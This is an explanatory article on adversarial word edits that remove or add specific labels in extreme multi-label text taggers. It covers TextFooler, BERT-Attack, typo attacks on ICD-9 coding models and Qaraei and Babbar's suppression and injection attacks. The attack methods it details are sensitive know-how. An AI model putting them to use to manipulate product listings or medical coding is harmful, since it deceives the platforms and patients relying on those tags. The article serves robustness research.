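# Adversarial word edits that remove or add labels in extreme multi-label text classification

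## What a large-label text tagger does, and what it means to attack one label

Extreme multi-label text classification (XMTC) is the task of tagging a document with a few labels from a set of thousands to millions. An online shop needs it to file a product description under several categories, and a site that organises encyclopedia articles by topic needs it to suggest tags. Hospitals face a similar task when they attach diagnosis codes to patient records, as do libraries when they catalogue books by subject. The German National Library's authority file holds 1.4 million concepts. *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?* (Kähler, Konermann and colleagues, 2026) compared tagging methods on the library's books, using the 204,056 concepts that cataloguers had already applied to contemporary German scientific literature.

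An adversarial edit is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier err. For a text tagger, the edit usually swaps a few words, ideally with so little effect on meaning that a reader would still give the document the same tags. In *Adversarial Examples for Extreme Multilabel Text Classification*, Qaraei and Babbar (2021) applied the idea to XMTC and asked whether an attacker can remove or add one particular label.

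### From scores to a short list

The tagger (here, the classifier under attack) computes a score for every label and returns the k labels with the highest scores, called the top-k. In the main attack experiments, k is 5. Whether a label is returned depends on the other labels' scores as well as its own, so it drops out once five others score higher, even if its own score has barely changed.

One of Qaraei and Babbar's examples is the Wikipedia article on Gregg shorthand, a writing system. The article has sixteen true tags. The tagger APLC-XLNet returned *language*, *writing*, *wikipedia*, *typography* and *shorthand*, in that order. All of these except *typography* are true tags.

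Precision at k, or P@k, is the share of the returned labels that are correct:

$$P@k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_{r(i)}$$

Here r(i) is the label in place i, and y is 1 for a true label and 0 for any other. For the shorthand article, P@5 is 4/5, or 0.8, and P@3 is 1. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) gives more weight to correct labels near the top. A correct label in place i scores 1/log₂(i+1), which is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.39 in fifth. The nDCG is the sum of these scores divided by the highest possible sum. Five correct labels would score 2.95. The fourth label in this list is wrong, which removes 0.43, so the nDCG is 2.52/2.95, or about 0.85.

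Both measures treat the human tags as correct, but the human tags are untidy. The people who tagged the shorthand article left out *typography* but included *cool*. A label counted as wrong may be a reasonable one that nobody added.

### The two datasets and their long tails

Qaraei and Babbar ran their attacks on two public benchmarks. AmazonCat-13K pairs Amazon product texts with product categories. Wikipedia-31K, which most other papers call Wiki10-31K, pairs English Wikipedia articles with tags from the social bookmarking site Delicious (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Enhanced Dual-Branch Learning for Large-Scale Multi-Label Text Classification*). The document lengths in the table come from *AttentionXML* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the other tagger under attack. The remaining figures are Qaraei and Babbar's.

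| | AmazonCat-13K | Wikipedia-31K |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 13,330 | 30,938 |
| Training documents | 1,186,239 | 14,146 |
| Test documents | 306,782 | 6,616 |
| Average labels per document | 5.04 | 18.6 |
| Average documents per label | 448.5 | 8.5 |
| Average words per training document | 247 | 2,484 |

The documents-per-label row follows from the other rows. AmazonCat-13K has 1.19 million documents with about five labels each, so about six million label assignments are spread across 13,330 labels. Wikipedia-31K has only about 264,000 assignments across 30,938 labels.

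Eight or nine examples are few to learn a label from, and the typical Wikipedia-31K label has fewer than that average. Two labels, *wiki* and *wikipedia*, apply to more than 87% and 81% of the documents. If the training set has the same shares, these two make up about 9% of all label assignments. Labels with many training documents are called head labels, and labels with few are called tail labels. This imbalance is general in XMTC, where label frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, so a few labels are very common and frequency falls off steeply after them. *Pretrained Generalized Autoregressive Model with Adaptive Probabilistic Label Clusters* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that on Wiki-500K, a larger benchmark, the most frequent 20% of labels cover about 75% of the probability mass. Tail labels are hard to predict, and Qaraei and Babbar found them the easiest to remove.

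The number of labels per document also affects what a top-5 list can show. An average Wikipedia-31K article has more than eighteen true labels, so the list omits most of them even without an attack. On AmazonCat-13K, the average product has about five categories, so losing one removes a larger share of its true categories. A product with only two true categories can score at most 0.4 on P@5, however good the tagger is.

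### AttentionXML and APLC-XLNet

AttentionXML begins with a vector for each word and passes the sequence through a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network). This is a recurrent network that runs over the text once from each end, so its output vector hᵢ for word i carries information about the words on both sides. Many earlier taggers used a single representation of the text for all labels. You and colleagues compute a separate one for each label by means of attention. Label j has its own learned vector wⱼ, and the weight of word i for that label is

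$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(h_i \cdot w_j)}{\sum_t \exp(h_t \cdot w_j)}$$

The weights for one label add up to 1 over the whole text. The weighted sum of the word vectors is the document's representation for that label, and layers common to all labels turn it into a score. Adding attention raised P@5 from 59.55% to 66.51% on Wikipedia-31K and from 63.57% to 66.29% on AmazonCat-13K. With hundreds of thousands of labels, this method requires too much computation, so AttentionXML groups the labels in a tree. Each label is a leaf, its probability is the product of the probabilities along the path from the root, and the model follows only the most promising branches. On these two datasets, though, You and colleagues used a tree with only a root and leaves, which amounts to scoring every label directly.

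APLC-XLNet fine-tunes XLNet, a Transformer language model pretrained on large text collections, for tagging. It represents the whole document by the final hidden vector of one special token and predicts every label from that vector. To save computation, Ye and colleagues divide the labels by frequency into a head cluster and one or more tail clusters. The model scores a head label directly. For a tail label, it multiplies the probability that the document has any label in the tail cluster by the probability that it has this particular label, given that it has one in the cluster. During training, the model computes the tail cluster only for documents with at least one true label in it, and it uses a smaller vector for that cluster (half the size, in the published settings). On both AmazonCat-13K and Wikipedia-31K, the labels are split into two clusters of equal size, so the tail cluster contains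 the rarer half of the labels.

Both models process only the beginning of a long document. You and colleagues cut each text after 500 words. Ye and colleagues cut theirs after 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) on Wikipedia-31K and after 192 on AmazonCat-13K. At these settings, each tagger processes at most about a fifth of an average Wikipedia article, and an edit past the cutoff has no effect on any score.

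### Where XMTC stands in 2025 and 2026

Both taggers are now old, but newer ones haven't improved much on them on these two benchmarks. Ye and colleagues (2026), whose first author also led the APLC-XLNet work, propose DualMLC. It runs a document through both a seven-billion-parameter language model (Qwen2.5-7B) and the smaller BERT, then averages their scores with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. They claim state-of-the-art results, in a comparison that includes MatchXML, a tagger from 2024.

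| Tagger | Wikipedia-31K, P@1 / P@5 (%) | AmazonCat-13K, P@1 / P@5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AttentionXML | 87.10 / 68.80 | 95.65 / 66.90 |
| APLC-XLNet | 88.76 / 69.63 | 96.14 / 67.58 |
| MatchXML | 89.30 / 70.89 | 96.50 / 67.69 |
| DualMLC | 90.78 / 71.94 | 96.90 / 69.14 |

Small leads in such tables deserve some caution. The 2020 paper that introduced APLC-XLNet reported a P@5 of 64.60% on AmazonCat-13K, three points below the figure above, and DualMLC's lead over APLC-XLNet is about half that difference.

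The gap is wider on less familiar material. In the German library benchmark, Kähler and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. On book titles, AttentionXML scored 0.342 and XR-Transformer, a Transformer-based tagger from 2021, scored 0.427. On the first 30,000 characters of the books, AttentionXML scored 0.124 and XR-Transformer 0.359. Kähler and colleagues attribute AttentionXML's drop to the fact that it can process only a short stretch of text, since a textbook's opening sentences are mostly formalities.

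Large language models haven't displaced the specialised taggers either. An ensemble of language models got the best ratings from the library's subject experts, and it also led on full texts when the scoring gave rare labels more weight. But it took about a second per book title, compared with about a hundredth of a second for XR-Transformer. In 2025 the library's production services combined XMTC methods with lexical matching, which looks for vocabulary terms in the text. The best system in *An Extreme Multi-label Text Classification (XMTC) Library Dataset* (2026) likewise relied heavily on traditional machine learning. *AstroConcepts* (2026), a study of astrophysics papers, found competitive results with a hybrid in which a small encoder proposes labels and a language model chooses among them. Kähler and colleagues name Renee and ViXML as newer taggers that they could not examine fully.

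All the methods in the library benchmark still produce a ranked list of labels with scores, so the same definitions of an attack apply to them. The 2021 success rates are for AttentionXML and APLC-XLNet and may not apply to these methods, since a more accurate tagger could be harder or easier to attack.

### Removing a label, adding a label

The target label is the label the attacker wants to remove or add. A suppression edit pushes a correct label out of the top-k, and an injection edit brings a wrong label in. Qaraei and Babbar call these "positive-targeted" and "negative-targeted" attacks, respectively, in their preprint, and "positive-to-negative" and "negative-to-positive" in the journal version. In both cases, the edited text has to stay close to the original.

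In the shorthand article, Qaraei and Babbar's attack suppressed the label *shorthand* by replacing one word, "executives", with "companies", in a passage about people writing their own letters on personal computers. The first four labels kept their places, but *shorthand* fell from fifth to seventh, and *history*, which isn't one of the true tags, moved up to fifth. The edited article is an adversarial example for the label *shorthand*, but for *language* or *writing* it is an ordinary document that the tagger still handles correctly. A spam filter gives a single answer, which an attack either changes or doesn't, whereas an attack on a tagger can change some labels and not others, so one has to name the label before asking whether the attack worked.

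One also has to state k, because whether an edit succeeds depends on it. *Shorthand* started in last place on the list, so a small drop in rank was enough to remove it. The same edit would have failed if the tagger had returned its top seven labels.

Accuracy metrics only weakly reflect this kind of damage. P@5 drops from 0.8 to 0.6 and nDCG from 0.85 to 0.72, while P@1 and P@3 don't change. Even the drop in P@5 is partly luck. The true tag *wiki* ranked seventh before the edit. If it had taken the open spot in the top five instead of *history*, P@5 would have stayed at 0.8 and the attack would still have succeeded. P@5 also stays the same when an injection attack replaces one wrong label with another. nDCG can also measure how much an edit disturbed the rest of the ranking, if the tagger's original scores are used in place of the true labels.

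### What the attacker can see

Attacks differ in how much access to the tagger they require. With gradient access, the attacker has the model's internals and can calculate how a change in each word's vector would move a score. With score access, the attacker can submit texts and see their scores, but nothing inside the model. With label-only access, the attacker sees only which labels the tagger returns. The literature calls the first "white-box" and tends to call both of the others "black-box", although they differ greatly in practice. A seller who can look up the categories of her own listing has label-only access, as most outsiders probably do.

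Qaraei and Babbar assume that the attacker can see label scores. This is a modest assumption for suppression, since the target label starts inside the top-k and a service that shows scores for the labels it returns would reveal most of what the attacker needs. Injection requires more access because the target starts outside the list, and the attacker can't tell whether an edit has helped unless the service also gives scores for labels it doesn't return.

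### Who would want to do this

In the December 2022 journal version, Qaraei and Babbar give commercial motives for these attacks. A company might use suppression to keep a rival's products from being recommended, or injection to get its own products recommended as often as possible. They do not make entirely clear whose product description the company would rewrite. The scenario makes most sense for a recommender system, which Qaraei's doctoral thesis, *Efficient and Robust Algorithms for Extreme Multilabel Classification* (2024), lists as one use of XMTC. The labels in such a system can themselves be products. The tagger takes the description of the item on the page as input and picks other items to show beside it, so a company could remove a rival from that list by editing a page it already controls.

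AmazonCat-13K has categories and Wikipedia-31K has readers' tags, so neither dataset has labels of this kind. The nearest commercial equivalent in the experiments is a product being removed from a category where shoppers would look for it, or added to one where it doesn't belong.

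## Earlier attacks on several labels and on text, 2017 to 2021

Qaraei and Babbar built their attack on ideas that two groups of researchers had developed separately. Researchers studying image classifiers had defined attacks that target some of a classifier's labels and leave the others unchanged. Ways to choose replacement words came from research on text, but mostly for classifiers that give each text a single label. The main overlap between the two fields before 2021 was a small study of hospital records.

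### Which labels to change and which to keep

An image classifier that recognises several objects at once produces the same kind of output as a text tagger, with far fewer labels. Song, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, which also appeared in the proceedings of a 2018 conference, defined two goals for attacking one. Let y be the list of true answers for an image x, with +1 for each label that applies and −1 for each that doesn't, and let H(x) be the classifier's own list of answers. In a non-targeted attack, any error will do. The attacker looks for an altered image x* that is close to x, has the same true labels, and satisfies

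$$H(x^*) \neq y$$

One wrong answer on any label is enough. In a targeted attack, the attacker names a set A of labels to flip and a set B of labels to keep. If r is the change added to the image, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_r \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_a(x+r) = -y_a \ \text{for } a \in A, \qquad h_b(x+r) = y_b \ \text{for } b \in B$$

This is the smallest change that reverses every answer in A and preserves every answer in B. The attacker doesn't care what happens to the remaining labels. *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2020) gives a realistic example. The makers of a stalking app want a malware scanner to miss that the app secretly records phone calls (set A), but they are happy for it to report GPS tracking (set B), because that lets the app pass as a parental control.

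Suppression and injection are both targeted attacks in which A holds one label and B is empty. Song and colleagues thought it "too arbitrary" to aim at one label without considering the rest. An empty B does have a drawback, since an edit that removes the target label counts as a success even if it scrambles the rest of the list.

This definition assumes a classifier that accepts a label when its score passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.5, so only the label's own score matters. For classifiers that rank labels, Song and colleagues replaced the threshold with an ordering:

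$$f_\alpha(x+r) \le f_\gamma(x+r) \le f_\beta(x+r)$$

Here f is a label's score. The attacker wants the classifier to reject the labels α and accept the labels β, and has no interest in the labels γ. Song and colleagues warned that this condition becomes too strict when γ covers most of the labels, and suggested comparing against fewer of them. On AmazonCat-13K, an attacker who wanted to suppress one category would have to push it below thousands of irrelevant ones, even though sixth place would be enough.

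Their experiments used photographs from the PASCAL VOC collections, which have 20 possible labels, and the neural network Inception v3. One test tried to remove the label *person* from 100 images and another tried to add *sheep* to 100 images, both while keeping the other 19 labels fixed. A threshold-based attack (ML-CW) removed *person* from 93 images and added *sheep* to 92. One of their ranking attacks, Rank II, removed *person* from all 100 and added *sheep* to 85, with larger changes to the pixels. These results don't establish that adding a label is harder than removing one, because *person* was the most common label in the data and *sheep* the least common, and label frequency could also explain the difference.

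A simpler ranking attack, Rank I, flipped *person* in only 2 of the 100 images. Its optimisation stopped once it met its goal of ranking *person* below the image's other true labels, but the score for *person* was usually still above the 0.5 threshold at that point. The success rate therefore depends on how the classifier turns scores into labels.

### Attacking a top-k list

Hu, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *TkML-AP*, wrote objectives for classifiers that return a fixed number of labels. Let Y be the set of true labels and f₍ₖ₊₁₎ the score in place k+1, just outside the list. Their untargeted attack looks for the smallest change z to the image such that

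$$\max_{j \in Y} f_j(x+z) \le f_{(k+1)}(x+z)$$

If the highest-scoring true label is no better than place k+1, no true label is left in the top-k. To search for such a change, they turned the condition into a loss:

$$\left[\max_{j \in Y} f_j(x+z) - f_{(k+1)}(x+z)\right]_+$$

The brackets with a plus sign mean that negative values count as zero. The loss measures how far the highest-scoring true label is from dropping out, and it reaches zero when that label drops out. Replacing the maximum over all true labels with the score of a single label gives the loss for suppressing that label.

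In the targeted version, the attacker picks k wrong labels, a set Ỹ, and tries to make them the whole list. The loss is the sum of the k highest scores minus the sum of the scores of the chosen labels:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} f_{(j)}(x+z) - \sum_{j \in \tilde{Y}} f_j(x+z)$$

The scores of any k labels add up to at most the sum of the k highest scores, so this is never negative, and it is zero when the chosen labels are the top k.

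Both losses depend on sorting the scores, and gradient methods cope badly with sorting because labels trade places abruptly. Hu and colleagues got round this with an identity that gives the sum of the k highest scores without ranking them:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} f_{(j)} = \min_{\lambda} \left\{ k\lambda + \sum_{j} [f_j - \lambda]_+ \right\}$$

For the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 with k = 2, the two highest add up to 1.6. With λ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.6. Any λ from 0.4 to 0.7 gives the same value, and any λ outside that range gives a larger one. The attack can then adjust λ and the image together by gradient descent.

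Hu and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly labelled images from each of two collections, PASCAL VOC 2012 (20 labels, 1.43 per image on average) and MS COCO 2014 (80 labels, 3.67 per image). At k = 5, their untargeted attack succeeded on 99.3% of the VOC images and 100% of the COCO images. kFool, an older attack they adapted for comparison, succeeded on 93.5% and 65.2% and needed larger changes. Their criterion for success is looser than the attack's objective. They count an attack as successful once neither the returned list nor the set of true labels contains the other, so an image with four true labels can count after losing one. This matters little for VOC, where most images have one label, but more for COCO.

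They also tested what happens when the attacker guesses k wrongly. Attacks built for a top-3 list succeeded on 99.6% of the VOC images when the classifier returned three labels. The rate fell to 3.6% when it returned five and 0.3% when it returned ten. The COCO figures were 100%, 26.5% and 3.9%. The loss is zero once the true labels are just outside the list, so the optimisation does not push them further down. An attack built for a longer list does work on a shorter one, but a success rate measured at k = 5 should not be taken as the rate for a service that returns ten tags.

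The targeted attack succeeded more often when the wrong labels it aimed for already had high scores. At k = 5 on VOC, it succeeded on 92.8% of images when the chosen labels were the highest-scoring wrong ones, 83.7% when they were random, and 66.6% when they were the lowest-scoring. On COCO the rates were 99.9%, 97.8% and 87.2%. In a set of 30,938 labels, nearly every wrong label initially ranks far below the top five.

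### The worst set of labels

Song and colleagues and Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows which labels to attack. Yang and colleagues asked how much damage an attacker could do by choosing the labels too. They measure the attackability of a classifier on an input x by the largest number of labels that a change of limited size can flip. In slightly simplified notation,

$$C^*(x) = \max_{T:\ \|r_T\| \le \mu} |T|$$

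where T is a set of labels, r_T is the smallest change that flips the labels in T and no others, and μ is the attacker's budget.

Yang and colleagues describe this problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the number of labels. They don't prove this in the main text. Because several labels can be true at once, T can be any combination of labels. With 20 labels there are about a million possible sets, and with the 13,330 labels of AmazonCat-13K the number of sets has more than 4,000 digits. A change that flips one label also shifts the scores of related labels, so the amount of change a label needs depends on which others are already in the set. If that amount were fixed, the attacker could simply choose the labels that need the least change until reaching the limit, despite the large number of sets. Instead, the attacker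 has to choose the set and find the best change to the input for it at the same time.

They get around this with a greedy search, which adds one label at a time. The plain version runs a separate attack for every candidate label at every step. The faster version, GASE, instead estimates how much the input must change to flip each label, by dividing the distance between the label's score and the threshold by the size of its gradient. The estimate is small when the score is close to the threshold and responds strongly to changes in the input. By their formulas, finding five labels out of 20 takes 94 attacks with the plain search and four with GASE. With 13,330 labels, the plain search would need more than 66,000 attacks. On four small datasets with 16 to 27 labels each, GASE flipped about as many labels as the plain search, or more.

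An attacker with one target label doesn't have this problem, because T is fixed from the start. This is one reason single-label attacks are practical on very large label sets, and also why their success rate can't be used to estimate the most damage an edit could do.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the properties that make a classifier attackable. For a linear classifier with weight matrix w, they derived the bound

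$$\text{worst-case loss on the training data} \le \text{ordinary loss} + \mu \cdot \max(\|w\|, 1)$$

A classifier is more vulnerable if it makes more errors, if the attacker has a larger budget, or if its weights are large enough to magnify small changes. The bound for unseen data adds a term for the rank of the weight matrix, which is low when the labels draw on a few common patterns in the input. Neural networks have a similar bound. These are upper limits, so a high value doesn't prove that an attack exists, but the experimental results agreed with the bounds. Penalising high rank during training reduced the number of flipped labels much more than training on adversarial examples did, though a strong penalty also made the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. A related paper, *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (2021), focuses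 on the links between labels, since a classifier is easier to attack if a change that flips one label tends to flip others.

### Why gradient steps don't work on words

All of these image attacks use gradients, except in the greedy choice of labels. An image is a grid of numbers, and the gradient shows how raising each number slightly would change a score. The attacker shifts every pixel a little in the direction that moves the score as intended, recalculates the gradient and repeats. The result is still an image, and a viewer may not notice any difference.

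A text tagger also represents its input as numbers, with a vector for each word, so it has gradients. But a slightly shifted vector for "executives" doesn't match any word. The attacker has to use the vector of a real word such as "companies", which may be far away, and the gradient is reliable only for small steps. The attacker also can't spread the change thinly over the whole text, because a reader can see every replaced word, and one replacement can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

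Some researchers initially tried to keep the gradient approach. In 2017 Zhao, Dua and Singh mapped inputs into the continuous internal space of a generative adversarial network, searched nearby for adversarial examples, and turned them back into text. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) reports that later researchers found such networks hard to use on text and noticed that the meaning shifted, so they turned to simpler methods such as misspelling, scrambling or deleting words.

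An attacker also can't try every combination of replacements, because a 215-word film review with 50 possible substitutes for each word has about 10³⁶⁷ versions. The attacks that Qaraei and Babbar drew on therefore first find the words that most affect the classifier's output, then replace those words one at a time.

### TextFooler: rank the words, then swap in synonyms

Jin and colleagues' attack, TextFooler, needs only score access. To measure the importance of a word, it deletes the word and records how far the score of the correct class Y falls:

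$$I_i = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \setminus w_i)$$

X is the text, and X∖wᵢ is the text without word i. If deleting the word makes the classifier switch to another class, the formula also adds the rise in that class's score. The attack sorts the words by importance and skips function words such as "the" and "when", since replacing them would break the grammar. Qaraei and Babbar later adapted this ranking to taggers by using the score of the target label.

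For each word on the list, in order, the attack then collects up to 50 synonyms whose word vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of the original word. Other researchers had adjusted these vectors so that synonyms lie close together. The attack discards candidates that are a different part of speech and puts each remaining one into the text. It then computes the USE similarity between the new text and the original, which is the cosine similarity between the vectors that the Universal Sentence Encoder assigns to the two texts, and discards candidates below a set threshold. If any of the rest change the classifier's prediction, the attack picks the one among them with the highest USE similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct class's score the most and moves on to the next word.

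Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. These are the results against BERT, then a state-of-the-art language model, on five classification tasks:

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before / after (%) | Change rate (%) | USE similarity | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 20 | 86.0 / 11.5 | 16.7 | 0.65 | 166 |
| AG's News (topics) | 43 | 94.2 / 12.5 | 22.0 | 0.57 | 357 |
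| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0 / 6.6 | 13.9 | 0.74 | 827 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 215 | 90.9 / 13.6 | 6.1 | 0.86 | 1,134 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8 / 19.3 | 11.7 | 0.76 | 4,403 |

AG's News is the closest of these to tagging, because its four classes are topics. It also required the highest change rate and had the lowest similarity, so the attack may have needed to change a text more to hide its topic than to hide whether a review was favourable. However, the articles are short, so each replacement changes a larger share of the text. Making the fake-news classifier call a real article fake was easy, but the reverse was much harder.

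The ranking step was essential. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy after the attack was 68.3% on MR instead of 11.5%, and 80.8% on AG's News instead of 12.5%. The similarity check made attacks slightly harder but noticeably improved the texts. In a comment about animated faces, for example, the attack replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used the check and with "diction" when it didn't.

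Human judges put the edited MR reviews in the same class as the originals 92% of the time. That test covered 100 short reviews with two possible classes, so it is weak evidence about long documents with many specific tags. The attack also chose some words that didn't fit the context. In "One man shows the ransom money to the other", it replaced "shows" with "testify", which is a synonym of "show" only in a different sense and is ungrammatical there.

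### BERT-Attack: let a language model suggest the words

A masked language model such as BERT suits that problem because it is trained to fill in missing words from the surrounding text, so it tends to suggest words that fit the sentence. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) kept the two-step design, ranking the words first, but used BERT to propose the replacements. The classifiers they attacked included some built from BERT. Li and colleagues report that their attack succeeded more often than earlier ones while changing a smaller share of the words, and that the altered texts were fluent and kept their meaning. *Breaking BERT* (2025) describes BAE, another attack from 2020, which uses a masked language model to insert words as well as replace them.

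A word that fits the blank may still change the meaning. For the ransom sentence, a language model might suggest "hands" or "denies", which are both grammatical but describe different events. Words from a synonym list are close in meaning but may not fit the sentence. Waghela (2024) proposes a gradient-based variant of BERT-Attack in *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, and lists a lack of attention to semantic similarity among the original's limitations, contrary to Li and colleagues' own description. This disagreement matters for an attack on a tagger because a replacement that changes the subject of a document may also change its correct tags.

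### Typos in hospital records

*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment* (September 2020) was the first work to combine text edits with multiple labels. In it, Raja and Tuwani attacked a model that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, has about 13,000 codes.

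Their data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The database contains 8,921 codes, but Raja and Tuwani kept only the 50 most frequent and the summaries that had at least one of them. This left 8,067 summaries for training, 1,574 for validation and 1,730 for testing. They trained two convolutional neural networks, which detect short patterns of words. One takes the strongest response to each pattern across the document (max pooling), and the other computes separate attention weights for each label, as AttentionXML does. They attacked only the max-pooling model because it had the better P@5, 0.62 against 0.54, and ran faster.

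The attack needs access to the model's gradients. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to each word and selects the word with the largest gradient. It then generates every possible typo of that word by inserting, deleting or swapping letters, or by replacing a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. For example, "hike" can become "hlike", "hke", "hkie" or "hoke". The attack keeps the typo that lowers P@5 the most and repeats the process on other words until it has made 10, 20 or 30 typos. As a control, Raja and Tuwani ran the same procedure on randomly selected words.

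| Typos per summary | P@5, words chosen by gradient | P@5, words chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 10 | 0.549 | 0.592 |
| 20 | 0.462 | 0.574 |
| 30 | 0.377 | 0.567 |

The average summary is about 1,400 words long, so 30 typos affect fewer than 3% of the words. They reduced the number of correct codes in the top five from about 3.1 to 1.9. Typos in randomly chosen words lowered the number by only about a quarter of a code, even though the attack still picked the most harmful misspelling of each word. As with TextFooler, most of the damage came from choosing the right words to change.

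In one summary, the changes included "tracheostomy" to "tacheostomy" and "tube" to "ttube". P@5 fell from 0.8 to 0.2, and the codes for respiratory ventilation and for venous and arterial catheterisation dropped out of the top five. A doctor would read the text as before. The main advantage of typos over synonyms is that they leave little doubt that the correct labels are unchanged.

The way the model handles rare words makes the attack easier. Raja and Tuwani replaced every word that occurred fewer than three times in the training documents with a single placeholder for unknown words. Most misspellings would become that placeholder, so a typo in "tracheostomy" has much the same effect as deleting the word. A spelling corrector could undo some of the damage. Raja and Tuwani suggest a medical dictionary as a partial defence, but it would not catch an attack that swaps one correctly spelled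 word for another.

The attack also differs from suppression and injection in its goal. It aims to lower P@5 rather than to remove or add a particular code, so it is non-targeted in Song and colleagues' terms. In one summary, though, ten typos raised P@5 from 0.2 to 0.8, because the procedure keeps the least helpful typo even when every typo it tries improves the result.

Raja and Tuwani's preprint appeared more than two years before the journal version of Qaraei and Babbar's study. The journal paper's claim that no one had attacked multi-label text classifiers is therefore too broad. It could still be true of extreme multi-label classifiers, since the preprint's 50 codes are a small label set.

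### Rare labels, and another meaning of "adversarial"

Raja and Tuwani left out the other 8,871 codes partly because the annotations for them are noisy and partly because they thought attacking them would be too easy. They argued that a model that has seen only a few examples of a code probably recognises it by a few keywords, which an attacker could add or delete. They expected frequent codes to be harder to attack because the model has to learn more than a keyword list. They didn't test this, but Qaraei and Babbar found that tail labels are the easiest to remove, which agrees with the prediction about deleting keywords.

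Babbar and Schölkopf (2018), in *Adversarial Extreme Multi-label Classification*, had considered the same weakness as a training problem. The "adversary" in this paper is the ordinary difference between training and test documents. The paper involves no deliberate edits to documents, unlike the later attack study that Babbar co-authored. For example, a rare label on Amazon may have two training examples, both descriptions of books about vision, and a test document on the same subject that uses mostly different words. This affects the tagger as if someone had changed the vocabulary on purpose.

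To prepare for such differences, Babbar and Schölkopf train each label's weights w against the worst shift x̃ᵢ of each training document xᵢ, within a limit on the size of the shifts:

$$\min_w \max_{\tilde{x}} \sum_i \max\left[1 - s_i \langle w, x_i - \tilde{x}_i \rangle,\ 0\right]$$

Here sᵢ is +1 if document i has the label and −1 if it doesn't, and the sum measures how badly the label's scores fit the training data. Minimising the loss under the worst permitted change is called robust optimisation. With the limit they chose, the problem is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. The resulting tagger was up to 20% better, in relative terms, than a leading tree-based method on measures that give rare labels more weight. The shifts change a vector of word features and need not correspond to any readable text. Babbar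 and Schölkopf measured accuracy on ordinary documents and did not test the tagger against word substitutions.

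## The search for effective word substitutions, 2021 to 2022

Babbar returned to the problem three years later with Qaraei, this time changing real words in real documents. There are too many possible edits to test them all, so the attack has to search for effective ones. For a 200-word document with 50 possible replacements per word, Qaraei and Babbar's method tries at most about a thousand edits.

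### The three goals as formal conditions

Let S be the original document, S′ the edited one, Y the set of true labels, and Ŷₖ(S) the top-k labels for S. In the preprint, a non-targeted attack succeeds if at least one correct label drops off the list:

$$i \notin \hat{Y}_k(S') \quad \text{for some } i \in Y \cap \hat{Y}_k(S)$$

The journal version has a looser condition, which any new label on the list satisfies:

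$$i \notin \hat{Y}_k(S) \quad \text{for some } i \in \hat{Y}_k(S')$$

The list has a fixed length, so a new label enters whenever a correct label leaves, and every edit that meets the first condition also meets the second. But an edit can meet the second without meeting the first. For the article on Gregg shorthand, an edit that made the model predict the true tag *wiki* instead of the wrong label *typography* would count as a successful attack under the journal's condition, even though it would raise P@5 from 0.8 to 1.

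For targeted attacks, the preprint allows sets of target labels. A₁ is a set of true labels that the attacker wants off the list, and A₋₁ is a set of wrong labels that the attacker wants on it. The conditions for suppression and injection are

$$i \notin \hat{Y}_k(S') \quad \text{for every } i \in A_1 \cap \hat{Y}_k(S)$$

$$i \in \hat{Y}_k(S') \quad \text{for every } i \in A_{-1} \setminus \hat{Y}_k(S)$$

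The suppression condition covers only targets that are on the list at the start, and the injection condition covers only those that aren't. So if an attacker wanted both *typography* and *history* on the shorthand article's list, which already includes *typography*, the injection would count as a success as soon as *history* entered, even if it pushed *typography* out.

The journal version names one label for each goal and adds a requirement that the edit be as small as possible:

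$$\min_{S'} d(S, S') \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_1 \notin \hat{Y}_k(S'), \quad a_{-1} \in \hat{Y}_k(S')$$

Here d is a distance between the two texts, and Qaraei and Babbar measure closeness by the number of changed words and by USE similarity. Of the definition's two constraints, suppression uses only the first and injection only the second. Using both would model a company that replaces a rival's product on a list with its own in the same edit, but the experiments don't include that case. The preprint's experiments also use a single target label, so the change of definition doesn't affect the targeted results.

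Because text is discrete, this minimisation usually has no direct numerical solution. In both versions, the algorithm instead searches for an edit that meets the constraint within a limit on how many words can change. It returns the first such edit it finds, which may not be the smallest.

### How much one word matters

The attack first measures the importance of every word to its goal. It hides word i behind a blank marker, which gives the masked text S∖i, and queries the tagger again. If gₐ is the score of the target label a, the importance of the word for suppression is

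$$I_i = g_a(S) - g_a(S \setminus i)$$

A large value means that the label's score depends heavily on the word. For injection, the attacker wants the score to rise, so the sign is reversed:

$$I_i = g_a(S \setminus i) - g_a(S)$$

For a non-targeted attack, the formula adds up the drops for all the labels on the original list:

$$I_i = \sum_{l \in \hat{Y}_k(S)} \left[ g_l(S) - g_l(S \setminus i) \right]$$

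When there are several target labels, the preprint sums the targeted formulas in the same way. The sum can understate a word's importance. If masking a word lowers one label's score by 0.3 and raises another's by 0.3, the word's importance is zero, even though masking it might have removed the first label from the list.

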